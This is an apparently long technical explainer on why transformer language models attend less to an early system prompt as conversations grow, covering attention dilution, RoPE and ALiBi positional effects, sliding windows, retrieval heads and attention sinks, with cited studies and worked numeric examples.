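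*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how such scaling affects attention weights, using entropy, which is low when a head concentrates on a few tokens and high when it spreads its attention widely. In a 345-million-parameter model trained on 8,000-token texts, entropy changed by an average of 2.64 when the context grew to 64,000 tokens. A head with perfectly even attention would gain only 2.08 over the same range, so these heads had become less selective in addition to spreading their attention over more tokens. Logarithmic scaling halved the change to 1.31 and restored some of the lost retrieval ability.

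However, sharper attention is not always better. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) kept YaRN's changes to the position encoding but removed its extra sharpening, and a 4-billion-parameter model then did better on 512,000-token inputs. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, sharpened the attention of Llama-3.1-8B by about a tenth, and its answers got worse in every condition they tried. They attribute this to the model having learned to work with the ordinary softmax. Similarly, Veličković and colleagues found that Gemma 2B benefited from their sharpening method only after fine-tuning with it.

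Some heads also need to spread their attention. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) let each head learn its own scaling and found that, on a text-copying task, every head learned to spread its attention more evenly as the input grew. In heads like these, a low share for the system prompt isn't necessarily a fault.

Another approach is to limit the number of tokens that compete for attention. In Olmo 3, an open model, 24 of the 32 layers use sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to a stretch of recent text. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) therefore applies its long-context changes only to the other eight layers. A sliding window stops $N$ from growing, but it doesn't help the system prompt, because the prompt's direct share of attention in the sliding-window layers is exactly zero once the conversation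 is longer than the window.

Sparse attention instead selects a few blocks of text from the whole context. This can keep attention concentrated as the context grows, but the model must also select the right blocks. When Hu and colleagues tested one such design, Native Sparse Attention, its attention entropy barely changed between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens. Yet its accuracy at finding a single hidden fact fell from 89% at 8,000 tokens to 25% at 32,000, because it ranked the right block first much less often. Another design with equally stable entropy, HiLS, still scored 99% at 512,000 tokens.

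### A few heads can still find early text

A head with a large enough advantage resists dilution for a long time. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found such heads in every long-context model they examined. They hid a sentence in an unrelated text, asked a question about it, and recorded which heads attended to it as the model wrote the answer. A head scored a hit when it attended most to a token in the hidden sentence and the model wrote that same token. The texts ranged from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, with the sentence at ten depths.

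Only about 3% to 6% of heads copied at least a tenth of the tokens they could have. Wu and colleagues call these retrieval heads. In a version of Llama-2-7B with an 80,000-token window, 12 heads responded to the hidden sentence in every context. To check whether retrieval depended on retrieval heads, Wu and colleagues switched off the 50 highest-scoring ones in each model. Scores on the test fell below 50 out of 100, while switching off 50 random heads did much less damage.

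The system prompt's average share of attention over all heads can fall even when the heads that retrieve it attend to it as much as before. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads, of which 40 are retrieval heads that give a 500-token system prompt 80% of their attention at any context length. The other 984 spread their attention evenly. When the context grows from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, the average share falls from 27% to less than 5%, although the 40 retrieval heads haven't changed. An average over the heads of one layer has the same problem, and if that layer contains no retrieval heads, the average doesn't measure them at all.

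A hit means only that a token in the hidden sentence had the largest attention weight in a head, and that weight can still be small. Gao and colleagues measured how much attention the answer gets in the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model a question, a passage with the answer, and enough other passages to fill the context. The answer passage had logits 7 to 10 higher than those of repetitive filler, but only 2 to 3 higher than those of passages on the same topic that lacked the answer.

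With different kinds of competing text, the share formula becomes

$$\pi=\frac{P}{P+\sum_k N_k\,e^{-g_k}}$$

where $N_k$ is the number of tokens of kind $k$, and $g_k$ is the advantage over them. Suppose a 125-token passage competes with 128,000 tokens of filler and has an advantage of 8. It gets 74% of the head's attention, despite being a thousandth of the text. If a tenth of the filler is then replaced with text over which the advantage is only 2.5, the share drops to 10%. Replacing all the rest lowers it only to about 1%.

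Accuracy followed a similar pattern. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, with Qwen2.5-7B at 128,000 tokens, 58% of the total accuracy loss came from the first tenth of related passages. But attention to the answer may not fully explain the loss. Once the context contained many related passages, removing unrelated Wikipedia passages improved accuracy about as much as removing related ones, until the context shrank to roughly 47,000 tokens. The formula predicts this only if unrelated passages compete for attention almost as strongly as related ones. Gao and colleagues measured the logits for repetitive filler and related passages, but not for unrelated Wikipedia passages.

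Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, compared the effects of length and competition more directly, using five models with up to 3 billion parameters. Each text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the code. With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time. When Liu filled the same space with sentences about other secret codes, accuracy was 11% to 21% at 8,000 tokens and more. Most of the drop came from sentences that gave a different code for the same word.

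In the eight heads that attended most to the answer, the answer's share of attention fell from 51–77% in short contexts to 17–31% among competing sentences. This share predicted errors far better than context length did. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy barely fell until the share reached about 35%, then dropped steeply. If system prompts work the same way, their share could decline for much of a conversation before anyone notices a difference in the replies. Liu did not test the effect of changing the attention weights, so the results don't show that the lower share caused the errors.

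It is also unclear how far this applies to system prompts. In these tests, the question names the thing to find, which gives the heads a query that matches it closely. If the system prompt says to reply in French and the user asks where to eat in London, the question doesn't mention French, so a head has to find the instruction without that help. Wu and colleagues' method would miss such a head, because it counts only heads that copy words into the answer. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) raises the same concern about heads that retrieve text by its meaning. Retrieval heads show that a transformer can find a few early tokens among tens of thousands, but an instruction that nobody has mentioned for forty turns is harder to find than a secret code that the question asks for.

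## Do rotary position encodings make early text fade with distance?

Dilution depends on how many tokens compete with the system prompt for attention. The prompt could also weaken through positional decay, if the model gave tokens less attention simply because they were further back. In the share formula, positional decay would lower $g$, the prompt's logit advantage, while dilution raises $N$. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), the most common way to encode token positions, makes attention logits rise and fall in waves with distance. Whether this works against early text depends on what a head has learned, although papers on long contexts often blame RoPE for positional decay.

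### How RoPE encodes distance

Without position information, a query and a key would produce the same logit whether their tokens were adjacent or 10,000 positions apart. In *RoFormer*, Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed rotating both vectors by amounts that depend on their positions.

RoPE first splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates, so a 128-dimensional head has 64 pairs. Each pair can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. At position $p$, RoPE turns the arrow of pair $i$ through the angle $p\,\theta_i$, where

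$$\theta_i=b^{-2i/d_k},\qquad i=0,1,\dots,\tfrac{d_k}{2}-1$$

The base $b$ is 10,000 in the original design. The first pair turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and each later pair turns more slowly. The turning speeds $\theta_i$ are RoPE's frequencies.

The dot product of two arrows depends on their lengths and the angle between them. Rotation doesn't change the lengths. If the query is at position $t$ and the key at position $j$, their arrows have turned by $t\theta_i$ and $j\theta_i$, so the angle between them has changed by $(t-j)\theta_i$. Moving both tokens 4,000 positions along leaves that difference as it was. Writing $m=t-j$ for the distance, the logit is

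$$s(m)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_i |q^{(i)}|\,|k^{(i)}|\cos(m\theta_i+\varphi_i)$$

where $\varphi_i$ is the angle between the two arrows of pair $i$ before any rotation.

A head with four dimensions is small enough to work out by hand. It has two pairs of dimensions, with frequencies 1 and 0.01. If every coordinate of the query and key is 1, the other factors cancel and the logit is $\cos m+\cos 0.01m$. The last column gives Su and colleagues' upper limit on the size of the logit.

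| Distance $m$ | Logit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 1.40 | 2.44 |
| 311 | −2.00 | 3.00 |
| 628 | 1.95 | 2.98 |

The logit falls almost to zero within three tokens, but is back at 1.40 at distance 100 and nearly at its maximum at distance 628. In this head, a token 100 positions back would get four times as much attention as an identical token three positions back.

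### What the decay argument bounds

Su and colleagues wrote that RoPE makes the match between two tokens decay as they move apart, and that this suits language because distant words should have less connection. Their argument uses a rearrangement of sums called Abel summation. Let $h_i$ be the contribution of pair $i$ before rotation, written as a complex number so that it records both the arrows' lengths and the angle between them. Let $S_j$ be the sum of $j$ arrows of length one, turned by $m\theta_0$, $m\theta_1$ and so on. Then

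$$\sqrt{d_k}\;|s(m)|\;\le\;\max_i|h_{i+1}-h_i|\;\sum_{j=1}^{d_k/2}|S_j|$$

with $h_{d_k/2}$ set to zero. At distance 0 all the unit arrows point the same way, so their sums are long. As the distance grows, they fan out and partly cancel. Su and colleagues plotted the average length of these sums over the first 250 or so tokens of distance, and it went down.

The inequality limits how large the logit can be, but the logit can rise or fall anywhere below that limit. It also applies to negative logits, which a shrinking limit would push up towards zero. The evidence that the limit shrinks is a plot for one choice of frequencies, not a proof for every distance. In the four-dimensional head, the limit goes up and down. With 64 pairs, it falls more smoothly because the waves average out.

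For some heads, the limit has no effect. Suppose a 128-dimensional head puts its whole match into one pair, with strength $h$. Its logit (times $\sqrt{d_k}$) can't exceed $h$. But $S_j$ and $S_{j+1}$ differ by a vector of length one, so their lengths add up to at least 1, and all 64 lengths add up to at least 32. The upper limit is therefore at least $32h$ at every distance, which is at least 32 times the largest value the scaled logit can reach.

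Later papers have often treated the inequality as proof of decay. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026), which studies models that read both images and text, presents it as strictly reducing attention with distance, so that a model attends less and less to an image as its reply gets longer. The same argument would apply to a system prompt, and it has the same gap. *ID-Align* (2025) points out that the bound isn't tight. *Towards Infinite Length Extrapolation* (2026) argues that RoPE logits don't decay at all in the long run, because each cosine keeps oscillating at full amplitude and the sum stays at about the same order of magnitude however far apart the tokens are.

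### Attending at a chosen distance

*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case against the claim that RoPE causes attention to fade with distance. The paper first proves that a RoPE head's attention score can peak at any chosen distance. Given a query and a distance $r$, the proof constructs a key whose arrows are already turned by the amount that the rotation over $r$ tokens will undo. Every pair of arrows then lines up at distance $r$, whereas at least some pairs are misaligned at any other distance.

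In the four-dimensional head, choosing $r=100$ changes the logit at distance $m$ to $\cos(m-100)+\cos(0.01(m-100))$. The logit peaks at 2 for the token 100 positions back and is 1.40 at distance 0, so RoPE doesn't force a head to favour nearby text.

However, this construction wouldn't keep an attention head focused on the system prompt, because the prompt gets one position further away with every token while the head's preferred distance stays fixed. A head tuned to a distance of 5,000 tokens would attend to a short prompt only while the prompt was about that far back, and then to the conversation after it.

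Barbero and colleagues also considered random queries and keys. If both come from a standard Gaussian distribution, the expected logit is zero at every distance, because a vector that is equally likely to point in any direction remains so after it is rotated. *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?* (2026) makes the same argument for any distribution that rotation leaves unchanged, and concludes that any decay in a real model must come from the learned directions of its queries and keys.

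### Matching tokens can still fade

Real heads work by matching, though, and random vectors don't match. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, therefore compared a random key with one that closely resembles the query. On average, the similar key's logit is higher by an amount proportional to

$$\sum_i\cos(m\theta_i)$$

This sum is largest at distance 0 and tends to shrink, unevenly, as the distance grows. The matching key's score falls towards the scores of the random keys, which stay the same, so the head gets worse at distinguishing the right token from the wrong ones.

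*Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning* (2026) estimates how fast the expected attention logit falls with distance. Because the rotary frequencies are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the fraction of dimension pairs that have rotated by more than a radian at distance $m$ is about $\ln m/\ln b$. Those pairs contribute roughly nothing on average, so the expected logit falls with the logarithm of the distance.

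Suppose a match would give the prompt's tokens an advantage of 6 without rotation, and the match is spread evenly over all the pairs. With a base of 500,000, each doubling of the distance reduces that advantage by about 0.32. Dilution already requires the advantage to grow by 0.69 per doubling to hold the prompt's share of attention at one half, and positional decay would raise that requirement by almost half. Once the share is small, it would fall roughly as $t^{-1.5}$ instead of $t^{-1}$. After five doublings, it would be about five times smaller than under dilution alone.

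The two sets of results are compatible because they assume different query and key vectors. Barbero and colleagues point out that considering only queries and keys that already line up leaves out the ones that don't, whose logits can rise with distance. The aligned case matters more for a system prompt, since a head that finds instructions has to match them well. But the estimate of 0.32 per doubling also assumes that the match is spread evenly over fast- and slow-rotating pairs of dimensions, which doesn't seem to be true of trained models.

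### Fast pairs for position, slow pairs for meaning

A pair's contribution to the logit can't exceed the product of its two arrows' lengths. Barbero and colleagues used this bound to see which frequencies matter in Gemma 7B, which has 128 pairs per head. They gave the model ten Shakespeare quotations and averaged the arrow lengths at each frequency.

In every layer, the longest arrows were mostly at the low frequencies. The model made noticeable use of the high frequencies mainly in the first and last layers, and a few heads accounted for much of it. In the first layer, one of these heads attended from each token to itself and another to the token just before, whatever the words were. Fast pairs are good at this because a shift of one token already changes the angle a lot. Llama 3.1 8B also used the slow pairs more.

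Barbero and colleagues think that the slow pairs carry meaning, because their angles change little as tokens move apart. They found that individual heads often use narrow bands of frequencies. One head that detects apostrophes seems to use fast pairs to check that the apostrophe is in the previous position and a slow band for the rest of its behaviour. If a head uses slow pairs to match an instruction, distance may weaken the match very little.

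How far the slowest pair of dimensions turns depends on the base, $b$. In a 128-dimensional head, this pair completes a full turn in $2\pi\,b^{126/128}$ tokens. That is about 54,000 tokens with a base of 10,000, as in Llama 2, and about 2.6 million with a base of 500,000, as in Llama 3. Suppose the query and key line up in this pair at distance 0, and the prompt is now 20,000 tokens back. With the smaller base, the pair has turned by 2.3 radians, and its contribution to the attention score has gone from $+1$ to $-0.67$. With the larger base, it has turned by only 0.05 radians, and its contribution has fallen by about 0.1%. Another 14 of the 64 pairs have turned by less than a radian with the larger base.

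The example overstates the loss for the smaller base, because Llama 2 had a window of only 4,096 tokens. Its slowest pair would lose about 11% at the far end of that window. Developers raise the base as they lengthen the window, so the slowest pairs usually turn only a little within the lengths a model was built for.

Barbero and colleagues proved that a head with a single rotation frequency, however slow, can't keep attending strongly to a target token in a long enough sequence, because at some distance the rotation will make the target a poor match. They tried leaving the slowest quarter of the pairs unrotated, which removes those pairs' dependence on distance, and trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch on 8,000-token contexts. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 4.44 on Wikipedia text, compared with 4.46 for ordinary RoPE. The difference is tiny,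 but it suggests that the model didn't need distant matches to fade in those pairs.

### What happens when the rotations are too fast

The usual explanation for why a larger base helps with long contexts is that it slows the decay of attention. Barbero and colleagues argue instead that it keeps the slow pairs lined up for longer. A larger base would help under either explanation, so the fact that it does help doesn't show which one is right.

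Men and colleagues' experiments are more informative because they used a base that was deliberately too small. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 4,096-token sequences with a base of 100, and it could retrieve information only from about the last 500 tokens. In a 128-dimensional head, that base gives a longest wavelength of about 585 tokens. So RoPE can make early text inaccessible when even its slowest pairs have wavelengths much shorter than the context. Fine-tuning the same model on longer texts with a base of 10,000 extended its range.

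They also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 32,000-token texts with different bases. Perplexity hardly changed, but accuracy at finding one sentence among many similar ones dropped sharply when the base was too small. A model can write fluent text from recent words alone, so fluent replies late in a conversation don't show that it can still use the start.

Men and colleagues calculated the minimum base that keeps the sum of cosines from going below zero across each context length: 27,000 for 4,000 tokens, 640,000 for 32,000 and 7.8 million for 128,000. This can't be a strict limit, since Llama 2's base of 10,000 is already too small for its own window by this rule. They note that stacked layers can pass information further than a single layer reaches. Their sum also weighs every pair equally, while a trained head can rely on the slowly rotating ones. *CoPE* (2026) likewise traces the fading of matches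 mainly to the low frequencies, so the slowest pairs would matter most to this fading in a very long conversation.

### Designs that do favour recent text

A different encoding, ALiBi (attention with linear biases), really does penalise distance. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, left queries and keys unrotated and subtracted a penalty from each logit:

$$s_{tj}=\frac{q_t\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}-\lambda\,(t-j)$$

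The slope $\lambda$ is fixed before training and differs between heads. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. As *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (2024) explains, the softmax turns this linear penalty into exponential decay.

ALiBi's distance penalty shrinks an early prompt's share of attention much faster than dilution does. Under dilution alone, a small share halves when the context doubles. In the ALiBi head with the gentlest slope, if all tokens match equally well, the prompt's share halves every 177 tokens once the conversation is long. At a distance of 20,000 tokens the penalty is 78, more than ten times the average spread of logits that Veličković and colleagues found in Gemma 2B, so no plausible match could offset it.

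Computers eventually round such small weights to zero. Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Goes Blind*, calculated that this happens after 124 tokens in the steepest heads of BLOOM, an older multilingual model, and after about 22,000 in the gentlest. Steep heads therefore use only a short stretch of recent text. Preventing the rounding made no measurable difference in small models they trained, which makes sense because weights that small contribute almost nothing.

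Changing the shape of the penalty did help. Schröder and colleagues replaced the distance with its logarithm, which turns exponential decay into a much slower power law, and also adjusted the slopes and capped the logits. They gave the models a passphrase at the start of a long filler text, roughly where a system prompt would be, and asked for it at the end. For distances beyond the training length, the score rose from 0.05 to 0.98, where 1 means perfect recall at every distance. The models had only 148 million parameters and the change combined three modifications, but the result shows how much a distance penalty can weaken recall of early text.

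Few recent models have that drawback. Schröder and colleagues describe RoPE as the default encoding in 2026. In the Llama 4 Scout layers that have no position encoding, distance doesn't enter the attention logit.

Sliding windows, which most of Olmo 3's layers use, are a more current cause of recency bias. A layer with a sliding window can't attend directly to the prompt once it is out of range, however well the prompt matches the query. Information from the prompt can still reach later tokens indirectly, because each layer can move it forward by up to one window. Twenty-four layers with 1,000-token windows could carry it almost 24,000 tokens, but each layer passes on only what its attention heads pick up. Beyond that range, tokens can get information from the prompt only through layers with full attention.

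### Measuring the decay in a real model

If RoPE causes decay beyond dilution, attention to a prompt should fall faster than the context grows. Xiang tested this in the first block of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model that uses RoPE, by following short prompts with human-written text. The first block suits this test because its queries and keys come straight from the individual words. A prompt token's key and a given word's queries are therefore the same at token 2,000 as at token 100, and only the distance and the number of competing tokens change.

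On average, the prompt's share fell as $1/t$ out to 2,048 tokens, as expected from dilution. Xiang's figures imply that it shrank by a factor of about 25 between 64 and 2,048 tokens, while the context grew by a factor of about 22. In the second block, the share fell slightly more slowly than expected from dilution. The extra factor of five from the earlier example does not appear.

That example assumed a strong match, but this block had none. If attention were spread evenly, the prompt's share of attention multiplied by the context length would equal the prompt's length, roughly 30 tokens in these tests. Xiang found values between 6 and 11. So the block gave the prompt well under half of an even share from 64 tokens onwards, but the disadvantage didn't keep growing. This fits the finding in *HoPE* (2024) that trained models learn attention that decays over short distances but not steadily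 over the whole context.

The share also swung by about 30% around the $1/t$ curve as it fell. Dilution should roughly halve a small share each time the text doubles in length, but the share fell by only about a quarter between 128 and 256 tokens, and by more than 60% between 512 and 1,024. Measuring only one of these ranges could make the decline look slower or faster than it was overall.

A sum of cosines would produce waves like these. According to earlier work on "attention waves" described in *Mitigating Position Bias in Transformers via Layer-Specific Positional Embedding Scaling* (2026), the waves come mainly from RoPE, and a model may miss important information that falls in a trough. One remedy is to run several copies of the model with different RoPE bases, so that their troughs fall in different places, and combine their predictions.

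Xiang also suspects that the rotations cancel one another at certain distances, but didn't match the swings to particular frequencies. The cause does seem to be position rather than content. Shuffling the text's sentences barely changed the corresponding pattern in the first layer's hidden states, and a similar bump in Pythia-160m also remained after shuffling.

The prompt's trace in the hidden state swings more than its attention share, which Xiang suggests is because the value vectors also carry the phase of the rotation. This part of Xiang's explanation doesn't work, because RoPE rotates only queries and keys, and in the first block a token's value depends on that token alone. The size of the swings is still unexplained, and so is the lack of a similar late slowdown in the first two layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where Xiang didn't measure attention.

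These measurements make it unlikely that RoPE steadily penalises early text in every layer. They can't rule out decay in the deeper heads that recognise instructions, where distance could weaken strong matches. An experiment could test those heads by keeping all the text in place but renumbering the system prompt's positions so that the model treats it as closer to the reply. The number of competing tokens would stay the same, so any change in the prompt's share of attention would come from distance.

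## Why can the first token draw heavy attention while the instructions lose influence?

In many language models, the first token in the context is an attention sink, which gets far more attention than any other token and keeps much of it as the text grows. *SinkTrack* (Liu, Chen and Wang, 2026) plots attention as models generate text and shows it fading on the other early tokens while staying high on the first. The first token is often a marker that the software puts just before the system prompt.

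The first token can't pass on the instructions, because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. When it is a fixed marker, its key and value are the same whatever the system prompt contains.

### A head with nothing to read

A head's attention weights sum to one even when nothing in the context is relevant to it. The unneeded weight does the least harm on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on a token with a value vector of length 0.05, and the rest on tokens with value vectors of length 1. Its output has a length of at most 0.145, so the head has little effect.

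In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied an attention head in Gemma 7B that detects apostrophes, known from earlier work on RoPE. They found that the head attends to the start marker when there is no apostrophe to detect. In their plot, the start marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest, so the head changes the hidden state a lot after an apostrophe and hardly at all otherwise.

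In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token in Llama 3 8B also had short values. Its keys were short too, which would normally produce a low logit. But they pointed in nearly the same direction as most queries, so the first token had a much higher logit than the others.

### Dropping the first tokens and putting them back

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term in work on running chat models on endless text. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and this store grows with the conversation. An obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent keys and values.

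The models failed as soon as the first tokens dropped out of the store. When the store held only the last 1,024 tokens of a book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens along with the last 1,020 brought it down to 5.40. Xiao and colleagues then replaced those four tokens with line breaks, and perplexity was still only 5.60. The model needed tokens in those positions, but their content hardly mattered.

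They attribute the collapse to the softmax, which makes each head's attention weights sum to 1. If the sink holds 60% of a head's attention, removing it multiplies every other weight by 2.5. At 90%, the factor is 10. Heads that should have contributed almost nothing then add a large mixture of irrelevant text to the hidden state. Some models depended less on their first tokens. Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from 12.1 to 17.9 without them.

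Restoring the sink made the models fluent again, but it did not bring back the text that the software had discarded. Xiao and colleagues asked a version of Llama-2-7B about lines it had read earlier, with only the first four tokens and the last 2,044 in the store. Accuracy was 75% when the answer was 1,840 tokens back and zero when it was 2,300 tokens back. The remaining tokens had been processed while the answer was still in view, so they could have carried some of its content forward. Evidently they carried too little, at least for a detail in one line among many, though an instruction that affects every reply might leave more behind.

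A test on long documents shows the same loss. On questions about stories, Llama-2-7B-chat scored 18.7 when it saw the first and last 1,750 tokens of the input, but 11.6 when the streaming method kept only the first four tokens and the most recent 3,496. Keeping the first 1,750 tokens in the streaming method raised the score to 18.2. A chat service that kept only the sink and the recent messages would still write fluently, but the model would have no access to the operator's instructions.

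### When sinks form

Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if the first token got more than 30% of its attention on average. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads had one. The figure was still 91% when the input was random tokens, so sinks don't depend on meaningful text. Chat training also made little difference.

Gu and colleagues then trained small models of about 60 million parameters to see how attention sinks arise. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run, but did not appear when there was too little training data. They formed with every position encoding tried, and also with none, so RoPE is not necessary for them. When the researchers put the same token in the second or third position of every training text, the sink moved to that position.

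Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learnable key, paired with a value fixed at zero. The first token no longer had a sink. Instead, 73% of heads had a sink on the extra key, and the model predicted text as well as before. When they gave the extra key a large fixed value instead of zero, the sink moved back to the first token. So training produces a place where attention can go while adding little to the output.

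They also replaced the softmax with a function that scores each token separately, so the weights no longer had to sum to one. In models with a billion parameters, this cut the proportion of heads with a sink from 45% to 2.5% and made predictions slightly worse. When they made the new scores sum to one again in the small models, the sinks returned. This supports the idea that sinks come at least partly from the fixed total. However, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that no single mechanism produces sinks in all models.

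### A brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that so many heads need to do nothing because attention would otherwise mix tokens too much. Each layer replaces part of a token's hidden state with an average over other tokens, and after dozens of layers the tokens may become hard to tell apart. A sink slows this mixing.

To set a theoretical bound on how strongly one token can affect another, they multiply the attention weights along each route through the layers and add up the products. If sinks take 80% of the attention in every head and the other weights shrink to a fifth, the product for a route with two attention steps shrinks to a twenty-fifth. This would also weaken the influence that a system prompt has through later tokens. How much this matters depends on the heads that carry the instructions, which may have much weaker sinks than average.

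To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on the other tokens. The change spread much further when they removed the start marker. This result may overstate the sink's normal role, because removing the marker can damage a model in other ways. In small models they had trained with the marker always first, removing it increased the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

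The theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the first token got over 80% of the attention in 46% of the 8B model's heads, 73% of the 70B model's and 78% of the 405B model's. Small models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many. Gu and colleagues saw a clear effect of size only in the Pythia family, but they used a lower threshold of 30%, which nearly every head in their Llama models already passed, leaving little room for an increase.

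### Models that don't need a sink

A sink reduces the attention on the system prompt and the conversation by the same proportion, because the ratio between two tokens' attention weights depends only on their own logits. If the sink receives 60% of a head's attention, the system prompt and the conversation each get 40% of what they would get without it. Removing the sink would make the head's output stronger but wouldn't change the balance between them, unless training had also changed the logits.

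Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave heads another way to stay silent. The work comes from the team behind the Qwen models. After a head has computed its output $o_t$, the model multiplies it by a gate:

$$o'_t=\sigma(W x_t)\odot o_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the current token's hidden state after normalisation, $W$ is a learned matrix, and $\sigma$ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ means each coordinate of the output gets its own gate. A gate near zero switches off its coordinate, whichever tokens received attention.

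In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and slightly improved predictions. When Qiu and colleagues restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so that it could no longer shut off the head's output, the first token's share returned to 45.1%. The sink disappears only if the head has another way to shut off its output.

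Removing the attention sink barely improved long-context performance within the models' training length. At 32,000 tokens, the gated model scored 79.8 on RULER, a set of long-context tasks, and the standard model scored 79.5. When Qiu and colleagues used YaRN to extend both models to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 and the standard model 31.7. The researchers suspect that sinks adapt poorly to the changed position encoding. If sinks had been taking useful attention away from early text, the gated model should have done clearly better at 32,000 tokens too.

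OpenAI's gpt-oss models put the off switch inside the softmax. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has a learned bias $b$ in the denominator:

$$\alpha_{tj}=\frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{e^{b}+\sum_{i\le t}e^{s_{ti}}}$$

The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than one. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, a bias of $b=4$ would lower the largest weight from 0.67 to 0.11, and 83% of the attention would go to no token.

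*Attention Drift* (Eldenk, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) reports a sink on the first token in Llama, on the second in Qwen, and none in gpt-oss. It also names Qwen3-Next as a released model with gated attention. In a small helper model trained to predict gpt-oss's next tokens, some attention still collected on the recurring markers of the chat format. A long chat has many such markers, so checking only the first token may miss some of this attention.

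None of these results shows that removing sinks makes a model follow its system prompt better. Qiu and colleagues report scores for knowledge, reasoning, maths, code and long contexts, none of which measures this. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on conflicts between system and user messages. When users tried to extract the system prompt, the larger model scored 0.83 and the smaller one 0.88, against 0.99 for OpenAI's o4-mini. When users tried to make the model say a forbidden phrase, the scores were 0.78 and 0.64, against 0.92 for o4-mini. OpenAI doesn't know why the gpt-oss models did worse, and they differ from o4-mini in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the bias term.

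*SinkTrack* took the opposite approach, using the sink to carry the prompt. When Liu and colleagues overwrote the first token's value vector with an average of the prompt's embeddings, the model produced meaningless text. A gentler version, which let the first token gather information from the prompt at every fifth layer, improved question answering in several models. So heads rely on the sink being nearly empty, but it can carry some content if adding it doesn't disrupt the model's normal computation. The tests measured question answering, including in dialogues, but not adherence to a system prompt.

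### How a sink distorts the prompt's share

Suppose a researcher counts the first token as part of the system prompt. The table divides one head's attention among the sink, the instructions and the rest of the conversation. The total $\pi$ adds the shares for the sink and the instructions, and the last column shows the instructions' share of the attention outside the sink.

| Situation | Sink | Instructions | Conversation | Total $\pi$ | Instructions without sink |
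|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the chat | 60% | 8% | 32% | 68% | 20% |
| Instructions fade | 60% | 2% | 38% | 62% | 5% |
| Sink shrinks | 30% | 8% | 62% | 38% | 11% |
| Head switches off | 90% | 2% | 8% | 92% | 20% |

When the instructions' share falls by three quarters, from 8% to 2%, the total drops only from 68% to 62%. A plot of $\pi$ would make this change look minor. If the sink shrinks instead, the total falls by almost half, even though the instructions still get 8%.

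Both errors could affect published measurements. Gu and colleagues found that sinks tend to weaken in longer texts, so if Li and colleagues counted the first token, part of the decline in their attention plot may come from the sink. Eldenk and colleagues describe attention in the small helper model for Llama 3.1 8B as moving from the prompt to recent tokens. But over eight guessed tokens, the share of attention on the prompt's sink fell from 46% to 8%, so much of the attention that left the prompt had been on a token with little content.

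Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much a sink can change a summary figure. When a translation model with 600 million parameters translated into four African languages, words in the source sentence got only 9% to 17% of its attention. Most of the rest went to the end-of-sentence marker. The similarity between the model's attention and a perfectly even spread rose from 36.7% to 70.7% after they excluded markers and punctuation.

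That paper's figures aren't fully consistent, since it elsewhere puts the words' share at 30% to 35%. The higher similarity also isn't necessarily the correct one, because the end marker in this kind of model can attend to the whole source sentence and may hold some of its content. The first token of a chat is safer to exclude because it can't attend to the text that follows it.

### Three ways to correct for it

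The simplest correction is to exclude the sink and rescale the other weights. In the table, this reveals a decline from 20% to 5%. But when the head switches off, the instructions' rescaled weight stays at 20% even though their contribution to the head's output falls by three quarters. Analyses should therefore report the original weight alongside the rescaled one.

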